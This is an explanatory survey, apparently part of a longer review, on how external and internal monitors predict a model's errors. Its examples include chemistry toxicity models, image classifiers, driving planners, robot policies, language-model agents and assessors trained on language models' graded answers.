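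Meng and colleagues then used an error threshold to label predictions as in or out of the domain, and compared these labels with the cutoff's decisions. The cutoff correctly accepted 84% of all predictions, correctly rejected 9.4% and wrongly accepted 0.64%. The paper reports that 95.4% of decisions were correct, but 84% and 9.4% add up to 93.4%. Depending on which figure is right, the cutoff wrongly rejected between 4% and 6% of predictions, and between 61% and 70% of its rejections were justified. Only 21–22% of rejections by the runway detector's external monitors were justified. However, this comparison favors the materials check, because its cutoff was chosen using the same errors that determined the labels.

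Another test showed a type of error that distance may not detect. The forest's average error on materials absent from its training data was 0.12 eV (electronvolts, the unit of the work function). When the researchers trained it only on surfaces with work functions between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on surfaces outside that range, the average error was 1.87 eV. A random forest averages training answers, so it cannot predict a value above the highest or below the lowest in its training data. A monitor that checks only inputs can catch this failure only if extreme work functions occur on unusual surfaces. This was true at the high end, where the check rejected every training surface with a work function above 7 eV.

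The check accepted about 95% of the candidate surfaces. After further screening, Meng and colleagues ran detailed quantum-mechanical calculations on about 1,500 of the accepted surfaces and found 209 with work functions below 2 eV and 227 above 6 eV. But they did not run these calculations on the rejected surfaces, so the search does not show how wrong the forest would have been about them or how many good candidates the check discarded.

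### Molecules and photographs

Some researchers doubt that distance matters much outside chemistry. Variational AI's analysis, *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, contrasts drug molecules with photographs. The company develops Enki, an algorithm for predicting drug properties, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can work far from their training data.

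The chemistry half of the analysis covers potency against 37 kinases, enzymes that drug developers often target. Potency is given as the IC50, the concentration at which a compound blocks half of the enzyme's activity. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. Error rose strongly with Tanimoto distance to the nearest training molecule, and the trend was similar for nearest-neighbour models, random forests and Enki. The trend persisted when the company measured distance with other fingerprints, or replaced distance with the probability its generative model gave each molecule.

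Variational AI converts squared errors in log IC50 into errors in potency. A mean squared error of 0.25 means that predicted potency is typically off by a factor of about three, which is similar to how much repeated measurements differ in a large public database. A mean squared error of 2 means that it is typically off by a factor of about 26.

Even a trend this strong leaves a lot of doubt about single predictions. Suppose half of the molecules are near the training data, with a mean squared error of 0.25, and half are far away, with a mean squared error of 2. The user tolerates errors of up to 1 log unit (tenfold), so the model is outside its competence when its error is larger. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, this happens on about 5% of the near molecules and 48% of the far ones. A monitor that rejects the far molecules and accepts the near ones catches 91% of the unacceptable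 predictions, but 52% of the predictions it rejects are acceptable. Its AUROC for detecting unacceptable errors is 0.78.

Chemists typically set the distance cutoff at 0.4 or 0.6, which also excludes most drug-like molecules. To represent drug-like molecules in general, Variational AI took random compounds that chemists had tested on other kinds of target. The vast majority were more than 0.6 from their nearest neighbour among the compounds tested against three common kinases (30,581 to 77,552 per kinase). The company argues that predictions with even a 26-fold error can separate potent compounds from inactive ones. If so, the models are competent to do that for many of the excluded molecules, but not to choose between two potent compounds.

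For photographs, the company used ImageNet and ResNeXt, a network that picks the correct class out of 1,000 for 80.9% of test images. The company measured the pixel-by-pixel distance from each test image to the nearest training image. This distance was unrelated to the probability the network gave the correct class. The company concluded that image classifiers have no applicability domain in pixel space.

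That conclusion is sound for pixel distance, but it does not extend to other distances. In pixel space, two images of the same class are no closer than two images of different classes. The closest pairs share a pattern of light and dark, so the image nearest to a Persian cat may be an electric fan. Anyone can test a distance on pairs of training examples by checking whether closer pairs have more similar answers. Pixel distance fails this test, and the smoothness argument gives no reason to expect errors to rise with a distance that fails it.

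The two halves of the analysis also differ in how unfamiliar their test inputs were. The molecules had new core structures, but ImageNet's test images come from the same collection as its training images, so probably few of them were unfamiliar in a way that mattered to the network. A fairer comparison would use new kinds of photograph and measure distance with features that reflect what the pictures show. DINOv2's features are one candidate, although they often fail to separate new classes from familiar ones in the same domain, as described in the previous section.

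### Driving scenes

A monitor can also describe an input in words that people use, and count how often similar cases occurred in training. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried this for a network that plans a vehicle's path. They described each driving scene by which of nine patterns it contained, such as a straight road, an approach to a pedestrian crossing, or a vehicle driving ahead. Their score for a scene is

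competence = min(n, c)/n × (1 − complexity),

where c is the number of training scenes with the same combination of patterns and n is the number they considered sufficient. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects in the scene, the obstacles on the road and the surrounding traffic. If n is 2,000, a combination that occurs 500 times in training and has a complexity of 0.2 scores 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20.

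When the planner was trained on data from Singapore and tested on data from Boston, its errors were smaller in scenes with higher scores, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10. The squared correlations show that the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. One error measure was the miss rate, the share of planned paths that end more than two metres from where the vehicle actually went. It rose between the lowest scores and the middle of the scale, when it should have fallen.

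Braat and colleagues suggest two explanations. The planner can be right in an unfamiliar scene, as when it correctly predicted that a vehicle would stay still behind another. The nine patterns may also leave out details that affect performance. They don't include the side of the road, and traffic keeps left in Singapore but right in Boston, so every test scene was unfamiliar in a way the score could not reflect. A richer description might work better, but adding patterns splits the training data into smaller groups, so more combinations would have few or no examples.

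### Rare facts in language models

For questions of fact, closeness to the training data could simply mean that the training text contains the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its correct answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

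A monitor cannot use this count directly, because it does not have the correct answer. It could count documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer, but a common misconception would also get a high count. Or it could count mentions of the subject alone, but that measures how well known the subject is, not whether any document contains the particular fact.

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) measured closeness with kernel density instead of counts, using a separate network to turn each text into a list of numbers. In a controlled experiment, they added paraphrases or exact copies of 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice exam to a language model's fine-tuning data. Both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them rose, and the density predicted the gain in accuracy.

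The result was much less clear for ordinary training data. The researchers divided the training text of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, into about 3.5 billion segments and compared density with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. When they estimated density from the 1,000 nearest segments, denser regions had slightly lower perplexity, as expected. When they used a random sample of segments, the relationship reversed, so a monitor based on this density could rank texts in opposite orders depending on how it sampled the data. Perplexity also differs from error, since a model can predict the wording of a question well and still answer it wrongly.

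*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect mistakes on rare facts. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a pattern, the rate of false statements after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should be wrong about birthdays at least 20% of the time. This is a lower limit on the overall rate, and it does not identify which answers are wrong.

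Testing how well coverage identifies individual errors requires a model whose training text is public. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used the RedPajama models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text and looked up how often each test question's sequences of one to five tokens occurred in it.

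On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the frequency of a question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. It did not help for questions about a supplied passage. This makes sense, because the model can read the answer in the passage and does not need to have seen it in training.

How often the model's answer appeared in the training text was more informative in some cases. When the answer was a short extract from a supplied passage, this frequency was strongly related to whether the answer was exactly right, though less so under a more lenient standard. For the other questions, accuracy did not steadily rise or fall with frequency. Very frequent answers were often wrong, partly because they included stock phrases that the model had memorised. In some cases the model had only repeated the label that introduces a question.

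Matching exact wording is also a crude way to measure coverage. In one set of general-knowledge questions, 44% of the five-token sequences never occurred in the training text, even though many were ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues did not count paraphrases, so their measure misses any facts that the training data states in different words.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched Pythia's training text for the facts needed to answer trivia questions. For each question, they looked for documents containing its keywords and the correct answer, then had another language model judge whether any of up to 100 such documents actually contained the fact. If none did, they also checked the ten documents closest in meaning to the question. They found support for 10,672 of the 11,266 test questions (94.7%).

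They then compared this with an earlier rule that treats a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answers it correctly every time. Of the questions that met this rule, 94.7% were covered, the same share as in the whole test set. Coverage was therefore apparently no rarer among the failures, possibly because the rule is so strict that it counts nearly every question as a failure for this model.

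Judging by these figures, checking for coverage would probably catch few errors on this kind of trivia. If the model always failed on the 5.3% of questions without support and failed on half of the others, a perfect detector of missing facts would catch only about 10% of the errors. The true share of uncovered questions could be somewhat higher, because human readers agreed with the judging model on only 82.8% of the documents they checked, and a single mistaken yes from that model was enough to count a question as covered.

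Kusuma and colleagues also built a system that does not need the correct answer. It retrieves training documents similar to the question, and a classifier decides whether any of them contains enough information to answer it. If none does, the system replies that it doesn't know. Otherwise it gives the model a relevant document, which makes the answers more accurate. The classifier could serve as an external monitor, but accuracy improves because the model is given the document, not because the classifier judges what the model had already learned.

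All of these tests used older models, and the tests since 2024 used fairly small ones, with at most about 12 billion parameters. Larger models probably learn more from a single mention and may make better use of their training text, so coverage could relate to error differently in current systems. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the developers of the leading models do not publish the training text.

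### What separates the successes from the failures

Distance predicts error when inputs that are close together have similar answers. Whether they do depends on the property being predicted as well as the input. Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026), in *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, compared the benefits of better molecular descriptions and better models. On 6,954 molecules from an outside source, replacing a fingerprint with 217 numerical descriptors reduced the error in predicted solubility by 0.337 log units, while replacing a random forest with a newer model reduced it by 0.064. For classification tasks such as predicting side effects, the description of the molecules rarely had a clear advantage.

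These experiments changed the model's description of the molecules, not the monitor's. But they suggest that a fingerprint omits much of what determines solubility, so two molecules with similar fingerprints may dissolve very differently. A monitor for solubility would probably do better with the numerical descriptors, while one for side effects might gain nothing from them.

For distance to predict error, the inputs must also differ enough in how well the training data cover them. The toxicity and kinase studies ensured such differences by deliberately testing models on new families of molecules. Almost all of the trivia questions had support in Pythia's training text, so missing facts could explain only a small share of the errors. A monitor that performs well on a test set full of new families may therefore do much worse in a laboratory that mostly works on familiar ones.

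Anyone with graded answers can test a distance measure before relying on it by checking whether errors rise with distance. This test is meaningful only if the graded inputs resemble those the monitor will receive. For example, Clark drew one training set of COX-2 inhibitors at random, so it over-represented common families. When Clark left out one molecule at a time and predicted it from the rest, the model's typical error was 0.49 log units, but most of the molecules probably had close relatives in the set. The typical error was 0.74 log units on the 229 molecules outside the training set.

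## What access to the model's own signals adds

A distance measure shows how far an input is from the training data, but it doesn't take the model's answer into account. Someone with access to the model can also use confidence measures, such as its class probabilities or the spread of its ensemble's predictions. These usually predict errors better than distance does, but on some inputs they are more misleading. Someone without access can get part of the same benefit by training other models.

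### Isolated inputs and borderline inputs

Suppose chemists describe each molecule by a single number, and molecules above 5 are mostly toxic while those below 5 are mostly harmless. The training molecules are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A typical classifier would estimate the probability that a molecule at x is toxic as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 5)).

A new molecule at 5.1 has close training neighbours on both sides, so every novelty measure rates it as safe to predict. But it is almost on the classifier's decision boundary at 5, and the classifier gives it only a 52% probability of being toxic. A new molecule at 14 is 4 units from the nearest training molecule, so a novelty measure rates it as doubtful. The classifier gives it a 99.99% probability of being toxic, and is right if the same rule holds beyond the training data.

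Klingspohn and colleagues give two reasons why errors concentrate near the boundary. Laboratory measurements are imprecise, so some molecules there have the wrong label, and the descriptors may miss the subtle differences that separate the two classes. A novelty measure ignores the labels, so it gives two equally isolated molecules the same score even if one is on the correct side of the boundary and the other is on the wrong side.

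### Ten datasets and six classifiers

Klingspohn and colleagues tested this reasoning on ten public datasets of 186 to 7,747 molecules. They trained six kinds of classifier on four fifths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every molecule had been in a test set. They compared seven novelty measures, all based on a molecule's five nearest training neighbours. One used cosine similarity, three used Euclidean distance and three used Tanimoto distance. The confidence measures depended on the classifier, and those for random forests and neural networks included class probabilities and the spread of the ensemble's predictions.

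For each classifier and dataset, the researchers ranked the measures by how well they ordered the predictions, with 1 as the best rank. They then averaged the ranks over the ten datasets.

| Classifier | Measures compared | Worst confidence measure (mean rank) | Best novelty measure (mean rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 11 | 3.45 | 6.10 |
| Neural networks | 11 | 3.50 | 6.65 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 1.60 | 4.30 |
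| Boosted decision stumps | 9 | 1.80 | 4.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8 | 1.10 | 2.95 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 8 | 1.10 | 3.55 |

For all six classifiers, even the worst confidence measure had a better mean rank than the best novelty measure. The best measure for each classifier was its class probability or the nearest equivalent, which ordered the predictions significantly better than chance on nine or ten of the datasets. Cosine similarity, usually the best novelty measure, did so on four to seven datasets. With random forests, none of the three Tanimoto measures beat chance on any dataset.

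The size of the advantage is easy to misread, because the AUROC in this study measures how well a score separates the two classes, not how well it detects errors. Klingspohn and colleagues ordered the molecules from most surely in one class to most surely in the other, and calculated the chance that a molecule of the first class ranks above one of the second. For random forests on the Ames mutagenicity data, this figure was 0.87 with class probability and 0.81 with cosine distance. The forest's predictions alone account for most of both figures. The forest correctly identified 82.3% of the mutagenic molecules and 77.0% of the harmless ones, so ordering the molecules at random within each predicted class would give 0.797. A perfect measure of reliability would give 0.959.

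These figures can be converted into something closer to an error-detection score. In a random pair of one mutagenic and one harmless molecule, the forest classifies both correctly 63.4% of the time (0.823 × 0.770), and these pairs are in the right order whatever the measure. It misclassifies both in 4.1% of pairs, which are always in the wrong order. In the other 32.6%, it puts both molecules in the same class and is right about one of them, so the order depends on which prediction the measure rates as more reliable. Class probability's score of 0.87 means that it orders about 73% of these pairs correctly, or (0.87 − 0.634)/0.326. Cosine distance orders about 54% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The Tanimoto measures scored 0.78, which corresponds to about 45%, slightly worse than guessing. This fits the recent ToxLens results, in which performance on the Ames test changed only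 modestly with similarity to the training data.

Class probability was useful in practice on the Ames data. The forest's error rate was below 10% among the 30% of predictions with the highest class probabilities, and rejecting the fifth with the lowest probabilities largely avoided predictions with error rates above 30%. Class probability was much less useful on a liver toxicity dataset, where the forest itself performed poorly and the score was 0.59 with class probability and 0.56 with cosine distance. Access to a classifier's probabilities may help least when the classifier performs worst, because a classifier that has learned little about a property has little information about which of its predictions are wrong.

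Klingspohn and colleagues also split most of the datasets at random, so many test molecules probably had close relatives in the training set, leaving little novelty for the novelty measures to detect. Distance predicted errors much better in the kinase study described in the previous section, which tested models on molecules with new core structures. None of the classifiers was a deep network, either. In the robot experiments described below, which used a deep network, a distance measure did much better than a confidence measure.

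### A committee that an outsider can train

Some confidence measures do not require access to the monitored model. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the class probability is the share of a molecule's closest training neighbours that belong to the predicted class. Anyone with the labelled training set can calculate this share and use it to check a different model.

Tetko and colleagues found that a more elaborate version of this idea works well. Five research groups had built eleven models to predict how toxic chemicals are to *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled pond organism. All the models used the same 644 training molecules but different descriptors and learning methods. The average of the eleven predictions served as a twelfth model. The researchers then applied 14 measures of distance to each of the twelve models, even when a measure had been developed for a different one.

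Ten of the measures compared molecules by their descriptors, their fragments or the pattern of their predictions. The other four measured disagreement within a committee of models, as the standard deviation of the N members' predictions ŷᵢ around their mean ȳ:

s = √(Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)² / (N − 1)).

If five models predict toxicities of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for one molecule, s is 0.07. If they predict 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 for another, the average is the same but s is 0.76.

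To score a measure, Tetko and colleagues sorted the molecules by it, divided them into groups and fitted a separate bell curve to the errors in each group. They then calculated how much more probable the observed errors were under these curves than under a single curve for all molecules. On 449 molecules outside the training set, the four disagreement measures had the four best average ranks. Disagreement among the eleven models was the best measure for eleven of the twelve models. For the twelfth, an ensemble of 100 neural networks, the best measure was disagreement among its networks.

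For one linear regression model, disagreement among the eleven models separated accurate from inaccurate predictions much better than leverage, the measure its developers had used. Leverage divided the molecules into groups with typical errors of 0.50 and 0.66 log units, while disagreement divided them into groups with typical errors of 0.36 and 1.2. For the neural networks, however, disagreement and neighbour distance performed similarly on molecules outside the training set.

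The eleven-model committee was not a fully external monitor, because it included each of the individual models it was used to check. The neural-network ensemble is a better test of external monitoring. With the committee left out of the comparison, disagreement within the ensemble was the best measure for ten of the twelve models. Only two of the twelve contained the ensemble's predictions, so this disagreement must have been the best measure for at least eight models that did not.

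Disagreement within the neural-network ensemble also separated small errors from large ones for another research group's model, a simple equation based on two descriptors, how readily a molecule dissolves in oil and how readily it accepts electrons. The equation's developers had found that distance from the centre of their training data did not do this. They had also excluded eight molecules that did not fit the equation, and the networks' predictions differed widely for five of them.

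Tetko and colleagues attribute the result to the training data. Different methods tend to reach similar answers when the training molecules determine the relationship well, but their answers diverge when a structural feature is rare, because the predictions then depend on each method's own assumptions. The same molecules therefore tended to be difficult for all twelve models, whatever their descriptors or learning method.

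An outsider who has the training data can monitor a model without access to its internals. The outsider trains several models of different kinds on the same data, gives each new input to all of them and raises an alarm if they disagree. If the monitored model's answer is also available, the outsider can check how far it is from the average of the other models' answers. This second check could reveal a fault specific to the monitored model, which disagreement among the other models cannot.

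Neither check works when every model makes the same mistake. In the earlier activity-cliff example, most models that favour smooth functions would make nearly the same prediction for the near-twin, so the committee would agree closely on a wrong answer.

Disagreement is also better at ranking errors than at predicting their size. Tetko and colleagues used cross-validation on the training molecules to convert disagreement among the eleven models into an expected error. For the first group of outside molecules, the expected error averaged 0.65 log units, while the models' actual error averaged 0.49. The estimate from the neural-network ensemble was closer, at 0.53.

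The researchers then retrained the neural networks on all 1,093 molecules and applied them to 48,774 substances from a European inventory of industrial chemicals. The expected error was comparable to laboratory scatter for only about 10% of the substances, compared with 67% of the training molecules. The networks' predictions had a standard deviation above 1 log unit for more than a quarter of the inventory, but for only two training molecules.

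The method requires the labelled training data and enough computing power to train several comparable models. This is practical for a dataset of a few thousand molecules, but not for a commercial language model that is extremely expensive to train and whose training text is secret.

### Distances measured inside the model

Someone with access to a network can also measure distance with its latent features, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. Training shapes these features around the task, so distances between them should depend less on differences that don't matter for the prediction.

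*Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (Toney, Farnood and colleagues, 2026) compares latent distance with several external distances. It introduces a fingerprint that describes a molecule by its three-dimensional shape. The fingerprint treats every pair of atoms as connected, weights the connections by four approximate physical interactions, and summarises each resulting network in 16 numbers. Unlike common two-dimensional fingerprints, it can distinguish molecules that have the same bonds but different shapes.

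The researchers trained graph neural networks, which treat molecules as networks of atoms, on four tasks predicting properties of small organic molecules and three predicting properties of metal complexes. They sorted the test molecules by distance to the nearest training molecule and measured how much lower the error was among the closest ones. Of the four external fingerprints, the new one gave the largest reduction in error on five of the seven tasks, but distance in the networks' own latent features was the most useful measure.

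In a different test, the researchers had used the new fingerprint to find each organic molecule's five nearest neighbours, then predicted the molecule's atomisation energy (the energy needed to separate it into atoms) from their average. The predicted and true values had a rank correlation of 0.999. Yet the fingerprint was only modestly useful for identifying a network's errors. One likely reason is that a network also learns the patterns that make neighbours similar. Its remaining errors then depend on what it failed to learn, and an external fingerprint contains no information about that.

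The gap was also wide for language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers and looked for silent failures, in which the agent leaves a task unfinished without any error message. Both of the main monitors measured distance from successful runs. The internal monitor used the agent's hidden-layer values at each step and took the largest distance in the run. The external monitor used a separate network to turn the agent's messages into numbers.

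On 660 runs, the internal distance detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for the text distance. Counting the steps in a run gave 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the internal distance still scored 0.679 and the text distance 0.543.

These figures depend on the kind of failure. In most failed runs, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human. Among failures with no tool error, the internal distance scored only 0.624 and the text distance 0.582. The agent was also a small open model that failed about nine runs in ten, so its failures may not resemble those of current commercial agents.

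The external monitor sometimes did as well or better. The text distance scored slightly higher than the internal distance on one of seven sets of arithmetic and financial problems. It also scored higher in an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, with 0.805 against 0.781. When a smaller open model played the customer, the text distance fell to 0.547 and the internal distance rose to 0.810. An external monitor of conversations may therefore need retesting whenever the other party changes.

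### Which layer to read

A monitor with access to a model must still choose which of its signals to use. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) compared five scores for a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy processes the images with a visual encoder, passes the result through a language model, and then generates a sequence of movements. The researchers recorded successes and failures on two simulated test suites and on two tasks with real robot arms, which were removing the lid from a pen and unplugging a network cable.

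| Score | Pen lid | Network cable | Average of all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance, visual encoder | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood under a density model, visual encoder | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Distance adjusted for spread, visual encoder | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Spread of 16 sampled movements | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Neighbour distance, after the language model | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

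The same neighbour distance predicted whether a whole run failed with an AUROC of 0.82 when it used features from the visual encoder, but only 0.57 when it used features from after the language model. In one simulated suite, the later features gave an AUROC of 0.31, so successful runs usually looked more unfamiliar than failed ones. O'Mahoney and Havoutis conclude that processing by the language model weakens the signal.

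The spread of sampled movements measures confidence by how consistently the policy chooses the same movement. It scored only 0.58, so the advantage confidence had on the ten chemical datasets did not carry over to this policy. A policy can repeatedly choose the same wrong movement, and its samples can also be split between two movements that would both succeed.

The best features came from the policy's visual encoder, which suggests that an external monitor might do nearly as well with an encoder of its own. The experiment does not settle this, because the policy's encoder had been trained further as part of the policy and the comparison does not include the original public version. Any monitor that relies on images would also have trouble with the pen lid, because the robot often grasped it correctly and then lost its grip, which the cameras could barely show.

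The distance may also detect failures that have already begun. A robot that misses the cable soon produces images unlike any in its training demonstrations, and on average the gap between successful and failed runs widened as the runs went on. The AUROC was 0.82 for whole runs but 0.67 for individual moments. A score that detects failures already under way can still help an operator stop a run, but it is less useful for deciding whether to let the robot start.

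A monitor can also check for the specific internal features a task needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* does this for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The researchers broke the network's internal description of each image into 512 components, such as runway edges or the colour style of a particular simulator. They then trained a monitor that rejects an image unless enough useful components are active. Using only 34 components, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96.

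That figure measures how well the monitor distinguished images with a runway from images without one. The images without a runway were cropped from the same pictures so that all four runway corners fell outside the frame. The network also made mistakes when the runway was visible. Its median error was 1.9 pixels, but much larger errors on some images, often those where something hid part of the runway, raised the mean to 4.4. On a typical approach, an error above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The test does not show whether the monitor would catch these errors. An external runway detector might also reject the images without a runway equally well.

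The runway study by Dario and colleagues is better evidence that internal features help in landing. It scored monitors on actual errors and found that the internal monitor's rejections were justified more often than those of the two external monitors.

### When the model's own signals mislead

The molecule at 14 in the opening example can also be used to argue against confidence measures. The classifier's probability depends only on distance from the boundary, so it keeps rising for molecules farther from the training data. If toxicity disappears above 12, perhaps because larger molecules cannot enter cells, the classifier is wrong about this molecule but still gives it a 99.99% probability of being toxic. A novelty measure would flag the molecule as unlike the training data.

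Deep networks can behave the same way. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026), a proposal for finding new antibiotics, warns that these networks can give high scores to molecules far outside the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues measured the problem in 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They set thresholds on several confidence scores so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

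Latent features can also fail because networks tend to discard information their task does not require, as with the tissue slides and satellite pictures described earlier. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's latent space. A distance measured in that space detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Every answer about a dog was wrong, so the distance failed to detect errors as well as unfamiliar inputs.

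Larger networks keep more of the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but not all of it. Researchers trained a simple classifier to make this distinction from a network's latent features, which gives a rough idea of the best result any monitor could get from them. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes.

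A monitor's builders also have to choose which of the remaining features to use. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated one foreign dataset from the familiar images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, and builders rarely know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

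Some of the paper's examples are less damaging if the aim is to detect errors. One test uses ImageNet photographs that are familiar to classifiers but make them uncertain because they show several objects. That uncertainty is a problem for detecting unfamiliar images, but it helps detect errors because classifiers are more likely to be wrong about such photographs. Another test uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Flagging low-confidence answers missed more than 95% of examples from a second dataset. But that dataset has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right about many of those examples.

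Their argument about ensembles also applies to committees that an outsider trains. Members of an ensemble disagree partly because limited training data leave several solutions possible. As the data grow, the members converge, and they may then agree on foreign inputs too. In one experiment, the researchers considered many possible versions of a network's final layer, weighted by how well each fitted the data. With more training data, these versions became more alike, and the uncertainty estimated from them became worse at detecting foreign images. A committee of different methods should be less vulnerable, because its members can still extrapolate differently, but the one Tetko and colleagues tested was trained on only 644 molecules.

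An external distance can therefore be useful even to someone with full access to the model. In the chemical studies described earlier, similarity to the training data identified large errors in predicted melting points that an ensemble's spread had missed. A distance can also reveal a single strange atom that an average would hide in a large and otherwise ordinary molecule. *Odor-Sight* (2026), a network that predicts whether a molecule has a smell, scores every atom by its distance from atoms in the training set and gives the molecule the score of its most unfamiliar atom. It uses latent features, but an external monitor could apply the same rule to its own description of each atom.

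Distance from the training data is especially important when someone chooses inputs because the model is confident about them. *PROFIS* (2025) designs possible drugs by searching for molecules that a classifier confidently labels as active. Almost every molecule it proposes will have a high class probability, including any that the classifier wrongly labels as active, so that probability can't separate good proposals from bad ones. PROFIS therefore uses each molecule's average cosine similarity to its three nearest training molecules as the measure of reliability.

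## Predicting a language model's errors from its past record

A chemist can measure how far a new molecule is from every molecule in a toxicity model's training set, but nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for a commercial language model, because its training text is secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Even with full disclosure, a monitor would have to search trillions of words, and the tests on models with public training text found only a weak link between coverage in that text and correct answers.

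Outsiders can look for a proxy for how often a topic appears in a model's training text. In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer counted Google results for eight sports leagues, then asked Gemini 3 Flash for the total playing time of one season in each league. Accuracy dropped sharply for leagues with fewer than about 50 million results. But the model could search the web while answering, so the count may reflect how easy the facts were to look up rather than how often they appeared in the training text.

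An external monitor can learn to predict a model's errors from a record of the model's graded answers. Anyone who can send the model questions and mark its answers can collect such a record, without access to its training data or internals. A monitor trained this way is a correctness predictor. If it makes its predictions before the model answers, researchers also call it an assessor.

### How to build a correctness predictor

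In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave a target model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and let it answer freely. Another language model, which had the correct answers, marked each response right or wrong. They used about 10,000 of these graded responses for training and about 3,500 for testing.

The predictor is a language model, usually Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each training example contains the target's name, the question, the response and a request to judge whether the response is correct ("yes") or incorrect ("no"). If p is the probability the predictor gives to "yes", its penalty is −ln p when the response is correct and −ln(1 − p) when it is incorrect. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the average penalty.

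This penalty is lowest, on average, when the predictor's probabilities match how often the target is right. Suppose the target gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. The average penalty is 0.61 if the predictor always gives 0.7, but 0.69 if it gives 0.5 and 0.76 if it gives 0.9. After training, the predictor's probability of "yes" is its estimate that the response is correct. The monitor is still external because it uses the predictor's probabilities, not the target's.

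As a final step, the researchers set aside 5% of the records to correct any remaining bias. They used these records to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's scores to the share of responses that were right. If only 60 of 100 responses with scores near 0.8 were right, the curve would turn 0.8 into 0.6. Updating the predictor's weights after every 16 examples, instead of after each one, also reduced its calibration error from 0.146 to 0.025, but made it slightly less accurate.

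Someone who can't train a predictor can instead put examples from the target model's record in the predictor's prompt. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues showed the predictor the five most similar past questions with the target's graded responses, much as VEGA checks a model's errors on the most similar substances. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor and Gemma3-27B as the target, this raised the AUROC for detecting correct answers from 0.725 to 0.796. The examples did not help when the smaller Qwen3-8B was the predictor.

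### What the question and the answer each contribute

Xiao and colleagues varied how much the predictor could see. The target here is Llama3.1-8B, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Information available | Predictor trained on this target | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

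A predictor given just the question can learn only which kinds of question the target tends to get wrong. If it also sees the option the target chose, it can check that answer against its own knowledge of the subject. The full response adds the target's reasoning and phrasing, including signs of doubt such as "I believe".

A predictor that is given the target's answer can check it against what the predictor itself has learned. If it has learned the capital of Australia, it can reject "Sydney" without any record of the target's mistakes, but this check is only as good as its own knowledge. An assessor, which isn't given the answer, doesn't need to be able to answer the question. It could learn from past results that a target often fails at long multiplication, even if it can't multiply either.

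Assessors also save the expense of running a model on questions it will probably get wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't skew their predictions.

### How much success an assessor can foresee

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for assessors, which predict whether a particular language model will answer a question correctly. They used the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They turned the text of each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of word sequences to OpenAI embeddings. For each model, they trained three classifiers as assessors on each version of the text, which gave 4 × 3 × 41 = 492 model-assessor pairs.

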